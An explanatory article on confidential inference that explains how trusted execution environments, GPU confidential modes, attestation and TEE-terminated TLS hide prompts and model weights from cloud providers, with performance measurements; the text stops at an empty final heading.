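# Encrypted inference on third-party hardware: hiding prompts and model weights from the compute provider

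## The parties, the machines and what each can normally see

Encrypted inference is a family of methods for running an AI model on someone else's computers without letting the owner read the input, the output or the model itself. Inference means using a finished model. A person or program sends it text (the prompt), and the model computes a reply. The field is also called confidential inference or private inference, which are arguably better names because the most common designs do decrypt the data, but only inside a sealed-off part of a chip.

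Companies that build large models often do not own the machines that run them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers that give up physical control of the hardware. Such companies rent accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do a model's arithmetic, from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Because the cloud companies run the machines, they can normally read what is on them.

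### Who the parties are

The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI laboratory Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The user sends prompts and receives replies. The model owner holds the rights to the model, especially its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it answers. The compute provider owns or operates the machines.

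For example, a hospital might send a patient's record to a model so that its doctors can get a summary. The hospital is the user, the laboratory that built the model is the model owner, and the cloud company whose accelerators run the model is the compute provider. Health data is a common concern in this literature. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes a thief taking health records from a cloud-hosted model used for insurance work, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator of an AI system could secretly sell users' names and medical conditions to advertisers or insurers.

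The hospital wants to hide the record and the reply from the cloud company, and perhaps from the laboratory. The laboratory wants to hide its weights from both the hospital and the cloud company. The cloud company has no secrets of its own to protect, but it wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot read theirs.

These wishes can conflict, because a laboratory may want to read prompts to catch misuse. OpenAI, for example, creates abuse-monitoring logs by default, which may contain prompts and responses, and keeps them for up to 30 days. A system can therefore hide the patient's record completely from the cloud company and still leave it readable by the laboratory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the user has to trust the model owner too, unless the user can check the program that handles the data.

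Often two of the roles belong to one company, and then there is something different to hide:

- **Model owner and compute provider are the same.** The laboratory runs its model in its own data centre, so hiding the record from the owner of the hardware means hiding it from the owner of the model. *SpliTEE* (2026) works with this arrangement. It calls the merged company the "service provider", which is also Pattern Labs and Anthropic's term for the compute provider alone, so a promise of secrecy from "the service provider" can mean two quite different things.
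- **User and compute provider are the same.** The hospital installs the laboratory's model in its own server room. The record needs no hiding from the operator, but the weights do. *SecureInfer* (2025) treats models on phones and other personal devices this way.
- **User and model owner are the same.** A hospital that has adapted a model with its own data may own the result and rent only the machines. Everything then needs hiding from a single outsider.

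The cloud company may rent out bare machines on which the laboratory installs its own software, or it may run the laboratory's model itself and sell access to it, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. In the second case, the cloud company operates both the hardware and the program that receives the prompts.

### The cryptography the rest depends on

Secret-key encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. It is fast enough for very large files, and AES is the usual method. However, both sides need the key before they can start. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

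A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 384 bits long for SHA-384. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signer computes a digital signature from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly this message.

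TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, combines these pieces. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. The two sides then agree on a fresh secret key and encrypt their traffic with it. The certificate establishes whose server has answered, but not which program the server runs or who can read its memory.

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption is the standard protection for the first two. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, for instance, lists AES with 256-bit keys for data at rest and TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit. Neither measure protects data in use. Running a model means multiplying the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, so the computation requires full access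 to the inputs, outputs and weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain.

### One request through an ordinary deployment

Suppose the laboratory rents virtual machines from the cloud company and runs its own serving software on them. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, but it is a share of a physical host that the cloud company divides up with a control program called the hypervisor.

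**The network.** The hospital's software encrypts the record with TLS and sends it. Someone tapping the line can see that a message was sent and roughly how large it was, but cannot read it.

**The host.** The laboratory's front-end program holds the TLS key and decrypts the request. From then on, the record sits in the host's memory as readable plaintext, so the laboratory can read it. The cloud company can read it too because, as Allen and colleagues note, the lower layers of software, including the hypervisor, have full visibility and control over the processes above them.

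**Tokens.** Models work on numbers, so the software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 entries. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the process that receives the web request also tokenises the text, according to its *Architecture Overview*. Tokenising doesn't hide the text, because anyone with the vocabulary can convert the numbers back.

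**Weights.** vLLM's documentation gives about 810 gigabytes for the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, which it spreads over 16 GPUs at roughly 50 gigabytes each. According to Jain and colleagues, the serving software copies the weights at start-up from the host's memory to the accelerator's over an unencrypted link, and they stay in the accelerator's memory in plaintext for as long as the service runs. An earlier attack called Hermes, which Jain and colleagues cite, reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded traffic on that link alone. A competitor with a stolen copy could serve the model at negligible extra cost.

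**Activations.** The accelerator now passes the tokens through the model's layers. Each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, and these intermediate results are the activations, or hidden states. They look like noise, and one might hope that the record is no longer recoverable from them. It is. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard language model with ordinary random initialisation and training, two different prompts produce the same final hidden state with probability zero. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collision. (The proof does not extend to models with deliberately rounded numbers, a common way to save memory.)

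They also built an algorithm that recovers the text. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can work from left to right, trying every vocabulary entry as the first token, keeping the one whose hidden state matches, and then repeating this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 1,000-token record takes at most 100 million trials, compared with up to 100,000 to the power of 1,000 for guessing the whole text at once. The attacker needs the weights and the hidden states for every position at some layer, and in an ordinary deployment the cloud company's machines hold both. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on the proof and identifies computing the answer efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

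**The key-value cache.** A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how much attention the token gets from later tokens, and the value is the information they take from it. Recomputing these lists at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. Serving therefore has two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it produces the reply token by token and adds to the cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) reports a size of tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and conversations.

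Large services often run the two phases on different accelerators, so the cache has to move between them. In NVIDIA's serving software, the first accelerator writes the cache directly into the second's memory, according to *Dynamo Architecture Flow*. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always process, move and store the cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow replies too much.

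Luo and colleagues reconstructed users' prompts from the cache in several ways. The most general resembles the left-to-right search on activations. The attacker runs a copy of the model, tries the most likely next tokens first, in batches, and accepts a candidate as soon as its cache entry is far closer to the stolen entry than the others in its batch are. A cruder method appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the captured cache and has the model generate the text. A third method solves directly for the input with matrix algebra, but it works only on older model designs and mainly on the first layer. The search requires the model's weights, so hiding them from the cloud company also makes the patient's record harder to recover. This helps little if the model derives from an openly published one, because the attacker can identify the original and download it.

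The software turns the output tokens back into text on the host, encrypts the text with TLS and streams it to the hospital. Until it is encrypted, the summary is as exposed as the record was.

Some data outlives the request. OpenAI may keep encrypted key-value caches on storage attached to the GPUs for up to 24 hours, to save work when a later prompt begins with the same text. It does not share these caches between organisations. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models from its own cloud, describes an extended cache with the same limit. OpenAI stresses in its documentation that the cache holds key-value data and not the prompt's text, but given the results of Luo and colleagues, the prompt's protection depends on the encryption.

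OpenAI offers some customers stricter terms, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. The promise covers storage, but the plaintext still exists in memory while the model runs.

The hospital always knows its own record and reply, and never receives the weights. The table shows which of the other two parties could read each item.

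| Where the data is | Record (prompt) | Reply | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the network, under TLS | neither | neither | not sent to the hospital |
| In the host's memory | both | both | both, while loading |
| On the accelerator, including the key-value cache | both | both | both |
| On disk, encrypted | whoever holds the key | whoever holds the key | whoever holds the key |

"Could read" describes what the provider is able to do. A cloud company would risk its business by going through its customers' memory, so *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes a provider that runs the agreed software faithfully but may study any data it handles. An employee with sufficient access, or an intruder who has taken over the host, could also read that memory.

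### Three routes to hiding data in use

Trusted hardware runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and produces a signed report of the software inside it. Computing on encrypted data, chiefly through homomorphic encryption, lets the server process an encrypted input and return an encrypted reply. According to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), the server can also hold the weights in encrypted form if their owner does not want to share them. Split execution keeps the sensitive steps on a trusted machine and sends the heavy arithmetic, in disguised form, to untrusted accelerators.

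In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature for inference at scale, and *Confidential LLM Inference* called TEEs the only pragmatic option. Jain and colleagues (2026) judge that most inference still runs without a TEE. They attribute this to the added delay, which they put at around 10 to 20 per cent.

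## How trusted hardware isolates a computation and proves what it runs

Before the hospital can safely send a patient's record to a rented machine, the hardware has to keep the cloud company's software out of the memory where the model runs (isolation) and let the hospital and the laboratory check this remotely (attestation). Together, these hide data from the compute provider, but whether the laboratory can read the record depends on the program it loads into the TEE.

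### Isolating a virtual machine from its host

AMD and Intel make server processors that can stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Each puts a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, and the result is called a confidential virtual machine. The laboratory can install an ordinary operating system and serving program in it.

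The protection combines encryption with access control. Each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AES circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when it is read back. Anyone who copies the memory from outside gets ciphertext, but the data is in plaintext inside the processor, which has to compute on it.

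With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with memory. It could save an encrypted page and put it back later, so that the virtual machine worked with stale data, or swap two pages without being able to read either. SEV-SNP therefore adds a table in which the processor records who owns each page and the address where the owner expects to find it. The processor checks this table before allowing access. AMD's earlier SEV lacks the table, which is why Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend SEV-SNP over plain SEV. In TDX, a small program signed by Intel controls how pages map to confidential virtual machines.

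The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off at any time. Neither technology promises availability.

Network cards and disks stay outside the TEE. To use them, the virtual machine marks some of its memory as shared and puts only encrypted data there, typically with TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for files.

### Extending the protection to the accelerator

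This arrangement works for a network card, which only passes data on. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs the plaintext in its own memory. In an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change that memory over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. They can also use it to read and change the control registers that configure the GPU.

If the laboratory attaches an ordinary GPU to a confidential virtual machine, the CPU protects the record while the serving software tokenises it. The weights, activations and key-value cache then go to the GPU, where the cloud company can read them. Anyone with the weights and activations can recover the prompt, so the CPU's protection achieves little.

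Researchers have tried to close this gap without the GPU maker's help, and Gu and colleagues review several attempts. HIX changes the input and output hardware, but it doesn't protect against physical attacks on the link or on the GPU's memory. SAGE uses a trusted program on the CPU to check the GPU's state and establish a root of trust there. Honeycomb analyses GPU programs before they load to check that they are safe to run. The software approaches work with GPUs that companies already own. However, an ordinary GPU has no signing key to prove its own state and no hardware to seal its memory, so the trusted computing base has to include extra software that does these jobs from outside.

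NVIDIA built the protection into its GPUs starting with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continuing with Blackwell (B200 and B300). The GPU still depends on a confidential virtual machine, which prepares its work and exchanges data with it over an encrypted link. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the design on an H100 by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to the closed components and reading patents.

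In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region. A firewall on the PCIe link blocks the host from reading it. Once the arithmetic units use the region, the hardware stops them from accessing any memory outside it. Only dedicated copy engines can move data out, and they encrypt it in the process.

Inside the region, the data is in plaintext because, as Gu and colleagues say, the GPU needs plaintext in its memory at runtime. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) differs, describing the data as also encrypted there. The firewall and the packaging protect the data. The packaging places the memory chips beside the processor under layers that are hard to open without destroying the chip.

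Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the about 4.2 million four-byte fields in the 16-megabyte window through which the host normally reaches the GPU's registers. They got non-zero values from 7.94 per cent of the fields in normal mode and 0.02 per cent (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. They couldn't establish whether those 1,042 fields pose a risk, because NVIDIA does not document most of them.

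**The encrypted link.** When the driver in the confidential virtual machine starts, it agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both sides derive their keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, with separate ones for each direction and purpose. To send the weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts them and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region.

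The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message that reveals any alteration. The two sides also keep matching counters, which they use to encrypt every message. If the host records a message and resends it later, the counter no longer matches and decryption fails. However, Gu and colleagues found that some control information, such as command headers, still crosses shared memory in plaintext.

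A newer standard called TDISP would remove the bounce buffers by letting the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly over a link with built-in encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors. It was not yet available on the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026.

**Debugging and counters.** Data centre technicians can also access a GPU through JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips, or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode disables JTAG and limits the management controller to basic health information. It also disables performance counters, which record how busy parts of the chip are and could reveal something about the work. Because developers need these counters, NVIDIA offers a separate development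 mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Anyone checking a GPU remotely therefore needs to know which mode it is in.

### Connecting several GPUs

The weights of the 405-billion-parameter model from the previous section take up about 810 gigabytes, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so large models have to run on several GPUs. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, called activations, over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. If this traffic is unencrypted, someone who can tap the connection can read the activations.

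Confidential computing can cover several GPUs at once, although some papers on AI governance still state that it works on only one at a time. That was true of the first software for Hopper, which allowed a single GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts data between CPU and GPU, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

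Blackwell GPUs have circuits for encrypting NVLink, but the software to use them came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed the B200 as generally available with one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A customer later confirmed in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590-series drivers. By 2026, NVIDIA described both the B200 and the B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid have run models on eight B200s this way.

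Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory per B200, so eight have about 1,460 gigabytes. That holds the 405-billion-parameter model and leaves around 650 gigabytes for key-value caches and other working data. The limit of eight GPUs applies to each confidential virtual machine, so a provider can serve more users by running many copies of the model in separate virtual machines.

Confidential mode is harder to use across multiple servers. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory that large services normally rely on, so data for another server has to go through the CPU and the slower bounce buffers. This especially affects services that move the key-value cache between separate prefill and decode machines, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much performance such a service would lose.

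For its Confidential Containers design, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. A cloud company that follows this design therefore cannot rent out two GPUs of an eight-GPU server confidentially and the other six in the ordinary way.

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, is supposed to raise the limit to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE and says it is in full production. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* page includes Rubin among the supported platforms, but its hardware table for Confidential Containers lists only the B200 and B300 servers for multi-GPU use. Outsiders have tested eight Blackwell GPUs in one server, so that is the safest figure for today's limit.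 The 72-GPU figure for Rubin is NVIDIA's own claim.

### Measuring the software

Isolation alone does not help the hospital much, because the cloud company could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was a confidential one. It could also use a genuine TEE but load it with a program that copies every prompt to a disk. The hospital needs evidence about both the hardware and the software.

The evidence starts with measurements. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. More software loads afterwards, and each component has to hash the next one before starting it. The hashes go into a measurement register, which software cannot set to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register according to a fixed rule:

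new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads firmware, then an operating system, then a serving program. The register takes these values:

- R₁ = H(0 || H(firmware))
- R₂ = H(R₁ || H(operating system))
- R₃ = H(R₂ || H(serving program))

The final value R₃ depends on all three components and their order. If the cloud company substitutes a different serving program, the register ends up with a different value. To change that value to R₃, the substitute program would have to find an input that takes the register from its current value to R₃, which is infeasible with a secure hash function. If software could overwrite the register directly, the substitute could write R₃ into it without being detected.

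The rule depends on each component measuring the next one before handing over control. If a flawed operating system started a program without measuring it, the register would not change. The measurements therefore have to begin with something the cloud company cannot replace, such as code fixed in the chip.

NVIDIA's GPUs also use secure boot, in which each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next and stops if it is missing. This restricts what can run, but an old version of the firmware with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, so it is also useful to have measurement record what did run.

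### Proving the measurements to someone else

The hospital cannot read the register itself, and it has no reason to believe the cloud company's account of it. The processor therefore signs a report. In a typical exchange:

1. The hospital's software picks a fresh random number, N, and sends it to the TEE.
2. The program in the TEE generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The program asks the processor for a report and supplies H(N || public key) as extra data. AMD's and Intel's reports both have a 64-byte field for this purpose.
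4. The processor puts together the measurements, its firmware version, its settings and the extra data, and signs all of it with its attestation key.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, recomputes H(N || public key) and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its data so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

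The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, the cloud company could save a report from a correctly configured machine, replace the software and keep presenting the old report. The public key connects the report to the channel the hospital is about to use. Without it, the company could forward the hospital's question to a genuine TEE and return the genuine report with a public key of its own, so that the hospital would check one machine and send the record to another.

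The signature is trustworthy only if the signing key belongs to a real chip. NVIDIA, for example, burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, this key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports. The full chain has five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the provisioner (the NVIDIA authority that certified the device), the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verification program checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching false chain. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

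The program then checks the GPU's report, which contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. It downloads a signed list of the correct values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares the measurements with it. The GPU accepts ordinary computing work only after the software in the virtual machine has marked it as ready.

The CPU and the GPU produce separate reports, so someone has to check both. The program that checks the GPU's report can run inside the confidential virtual machine, and the hospital can then use the CPU's measurements to confirm that it is the right program. NVIDIA also runs an online service that checks both reports together.

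| Skipped step | What an attacker could then do |
|---|---|
| Checking the signature and certificates | Write a false report with the expected measurements |
| Checking for revoked certificates | Sign false reports with a key stolen from one chip |
| Including a random number | Reuse an old report after changing the software |
| Including the public key | Pass on another machine's report and receive the data |
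| Comparing the measurements | Run a program in a genuine TEE that leaks every prompt |
| Checking the mode and firmware version | Use a development mode or firmware with known flaws |
| Checking the GPU | Attach an unprotected GPU to a genuine confidential virtual machine |

Even when the check is complete, a matching hash shows only that the TEE loaded a particular program, not that the program is safe. The hospital's comparison is meaningful only if someone has examined the program and published its hash. The measurements also describe the software only at load time, so if an intruder exploits a bug in the serving program a week later, the register keeps the same value.

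Trusted hardware frees the hospital from having to trust the cloud company, but requires it to trust the chip makers, which do not run the machines. The CPU's root of trust belongs to AMD or Intel, and the GPU's belongs to NVIDIA, whose firmware is part of the trusted computing base. Much of that firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot fully examine it.

Attestation also controls access to secrets. A model owner can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after the TEE passes attestation, which is known as key release.

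### What the protection costs

Attestation normally happens once, when the system starts, so it does not slow down individual requests. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed because the data in its memory is unencrypted. The slowdown comes from encrypting and checking every command or piece of data that crosses a protected boundary.

Much of this overhead is a fixed delay in each decode step, in which the GPU produces one token for every request it is handling. If protection adds 1 millisecond per step, a large model that normally takes 20 milliseconds per step produces about 5 per cent fewer tokens per second, while a small model that normally takes 2 milliseconds produces a third fewer. Increasing the batch size, the number of requests processed together, also makes each step longer, so the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of it.

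Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured a real case close to the second example. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on one B200 with vLLM and a batch size of 8. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.79 with it, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They traced the extra 2.28 milliseconds to the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and vLLM sent about 185 of them per step. The encryption itself used very little processor time.

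The slowdown from confidential mode therefore depends heavily on how the software sends its commands. Serving programs can record a long sequence of GPU operations, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the operations individually, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed them as one graph.

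Confidential mode also causes a large slowdown by making the GPU wait while each new token is copied to the CPU. Normally, the serving program makes this copy while the GPU is already working on the next step. Asad and Grunseid found that with an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program, Qwen3-8B's output fell by 34 to 39 per cent on one B200. Larger batches did not help. After they changed the software to handle the copying separately, the loss on one GPU fell below 1 per cent in most tests. However, they demonstrated this on a 72-billion-parameter model, where a fixed delay would matter less anyway. They also report that the change cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

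NVIDIA claimed in 2026 that confidential inference on Blackwell reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, using a version of SGLang modified for confidential mode. Output fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, so 98 per cent is near the best case, and the worst is 92.5 per cent. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its published table gives no figures for it.

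The independent results for large models on well-configured software are similar. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, and found losses of about 3 per cent on eight B200s and 1.5 per cent on four. Using fewer GPUs helped because there was less NVLink traffic to encrypt. (Confidential.ai appears to sell confidential computing, so it is independent of NVIDIA but has an interest in the result.)

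| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Loss in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and out | 4–256 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4–256 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 32 | 1.5% |
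| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 in, 256 out | 32 | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM | 8 | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 16–64 | 34–39% |

The 14.4 per cent loss is relevant to the hospital because it sends long records and wants short summaries. During prefill, the GPUs exchange a great deal of data over the encrypted NVLink connections, which slows them down. Decode steps are slowed less, but a short reply has too few of them to offset the delay. The loss also depends on how the software divides the model. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their results every time. With this method and 256-token replies, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9.0 per cent at 4,000 input tokens to 14.5 per cent at 32,000. A different model, Qwen3.5-397B, ran without tensor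 parallelism, and its loss shrank from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent over the same range.

Loading a model is slow as well, because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link. This hardly matters if the model then stays in the GPU for weeks. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied a service that kept switching between three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on one H100, with only one loaded at a time. Output was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode. With a 40-second deadline, the service answered about 50 per cent of requests in time in confidential mode and 70 per cent without it.

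These differences help explain why published estimates, such as Jain and colleagues' 10 to 20 per cent, vary so much. Measurement errors can add to the variation. Asad and Grunseid first recorded a 16 per cent loss on a workload whose true loss was 2 per cent, because earlier tests had left the GPU in a bad state and they had not restarted the machine.

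## How an encrypted prompt reaches the model and the answer returns

Once attestation succeeds, the hospital's software has a public key and evidence that the matching private key exists only inside a TEE running a known program. The record must still travel to that TEE, and the summary must come back, through machines that the laboratory, the cloud company and others operate. The protocols below keep those operators from reading the traffic. Services for the general public usually try to hide the user's identity too.

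### Why ordinary TLS is not enough

In a large service, requests rarely go straight to the machines that run the model. They first reach a load balancer, a front-end machine that spreads them over many servers. The load balancer usually holds the private key for the service's web address, so the TLS connection ends there. It decrypts each request, chooses a server and forwards the request, perhaps over a second encrypted connection.

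The load balancer normally runs outside the TEE, so its operator can read the record in its memory even if both connections use strong encryption and the model runs in a sound TEE. The hospital would not notice, because the certificate is genuine.

The remedy is to end the encrypted connection inside the TEE, so that the load balancer forwards only ciphertext. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, does this in its Model Vault Encrypted service. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the keys originate inside the TEE and Cohere never receives them. A laboratory that rents machines from Google can do the same with two open-source components from Google Cloud, described in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). One is for the customer's application and the other is for the server in the TEE, and together they set up a TLS session tied to attestation.

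### One request, step by step

Meta has published a detailed protocol for Private Processing, the system with which WhatsApp summarises messages and suggests wording without letting Meta read them. If the hospital's service followed the design in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last updated in October 2026, one request would go like this:

1. The hospital's software obtains an access token, which shows that it is a legitimate client but not which one. It also downloads the public key of the service's gateway.
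2. It starts a TLS handshake, with a fresh random number in the opening message. A relay run by another company passes this message to the gateway, and the gateway forwards it to one of the available TEEs.
3. A program in the TEE generates a new key pair and asks the processor for an attestation report that covers the public key and the random number. It puts the report into a certificate for that key and sends the certificate back.
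4. The hospital's software checks the report, the random number and the public key. It also checks that the processor's firmware is recent enough and that every measured program has a valid entry in a transparency log. If anything fails, it stops before sending the record.
5. Both sides finish the handshake and derive session keys. The hospital's software encrypts the record with them and sends it.
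6. The TEE decrypts the record. A program called the orchestrator works out which models it needs and sends them the text. The models run in other TEEs, so the orchestrator checks their attestation before it sends anything.
7. The orchestrator encrypts the summary under a session key and returns it.

Meta calls the combination of TLS and attestation "RA-TLS". The TEE signs its own certificate instead of getting one from an outside authority, as an ordinary website does. The client accepts the certificate because it contains the processor's attestation report.

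The session keys come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. The exchange uses a fixed public element g of a mathematical group in which it is easy to compute a power of g but infeasible to recover the exponent from the result.

- The hospital's software picks a secret number a and sends A = gᵃ.
- The TEE picks a secret number b and sends B = gᵇ.
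- The hospital's software computes Bᵃ, and the TEE computes Aᵇ. Both equal gᵃᵇ, from which both sides derive the session keys.

The load balancer can copy A and B, but it cannot compute gᵃᵇ from them. It also cannot share a key with the hospital by replacing B with its own value, because the TEE signs the handshake with its certificate's private key, and the attestation report covers that key. Since a and b are new for every session, someone who later steals the certificate's private key still cannot decrypt recorded traffic.

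In Cohere's version, the client leaves most of the checking in step 4 to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that evaluates the attestation evidence. The client checks the result and, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, refuses to connect if the environment is not genuine or runs unexpected code. The hospital therefore doesn't have to track certificates and firmware versions, but the service becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the vault runs on an Intel processor, the hospital depends on Intel both to make the chip and to evaluate its attestation evidence. Cohere mentions another, optional Intel service that checks the verifier itself.

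### Checking the software against a public log

The hospital's software cannot rely on one stored hash, because the programs keep changing. Meta releases a new base image for its confidential virtual machines about once a week. If Meta told each client which hash to expect, it could give one person's client the hash of a special version that copies messages to disk. The attestation would be genuine, and the client would accept it.

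A transparency log makes this hard to do in secret. Before Meta uses a new program, it sends the program's hash to Cloudflare, a network company, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a signature with a timestamp and serial number. WhatsApp contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects any program without a valid signature. To attack one user with a special version, Meta would have to log that version where outside researchers could notice it. The log also covers the processors, so an attacker cannot tamper with a genuine AMD chip at home and pass it off as one of Meta's.

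Meta could still log a harmful program openly, so someone has to inspect the logged programs. Meta releases them to researchers it calls eligible, and WhatsApp users can export a report of their requests with the attestation and Cloudflare's signature. Meta can delay publishing a program, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company has asked Meta to keep confidential. Meta also keeps the models and the system prompts (standing instructions to a model) private. Their hashes are in the log, so a researcher could notice that a model had changed but could not examine the change.

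Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. Proving that a log of n entries contains a particular one takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Meta notes that its log is a simple one kept by a third party, with no Merkle tree. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on Cloudflare, which keeps the log, to keep it complete and show everyone the same version.

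An attacker might also bring back an old version that was properly logged but has a known flaw. Meta's log entries therefore expire after weeks for the base image and months for the models. Meta can withdraw a bad version sooner through a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours with a signature valid for 24 hours.

Expiry dates only help if the TEE has the right time. A virtual machine normally gets its clock from the host, so a dishonest host could turn the clock back. To prevent this, Meta's TEEs fetch a signed time when they start and then count forward with a processor timer that the hypervisor cannot alter. The client also sends its own time, and the TEE uses whichever is later.

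### Hiding who is asking

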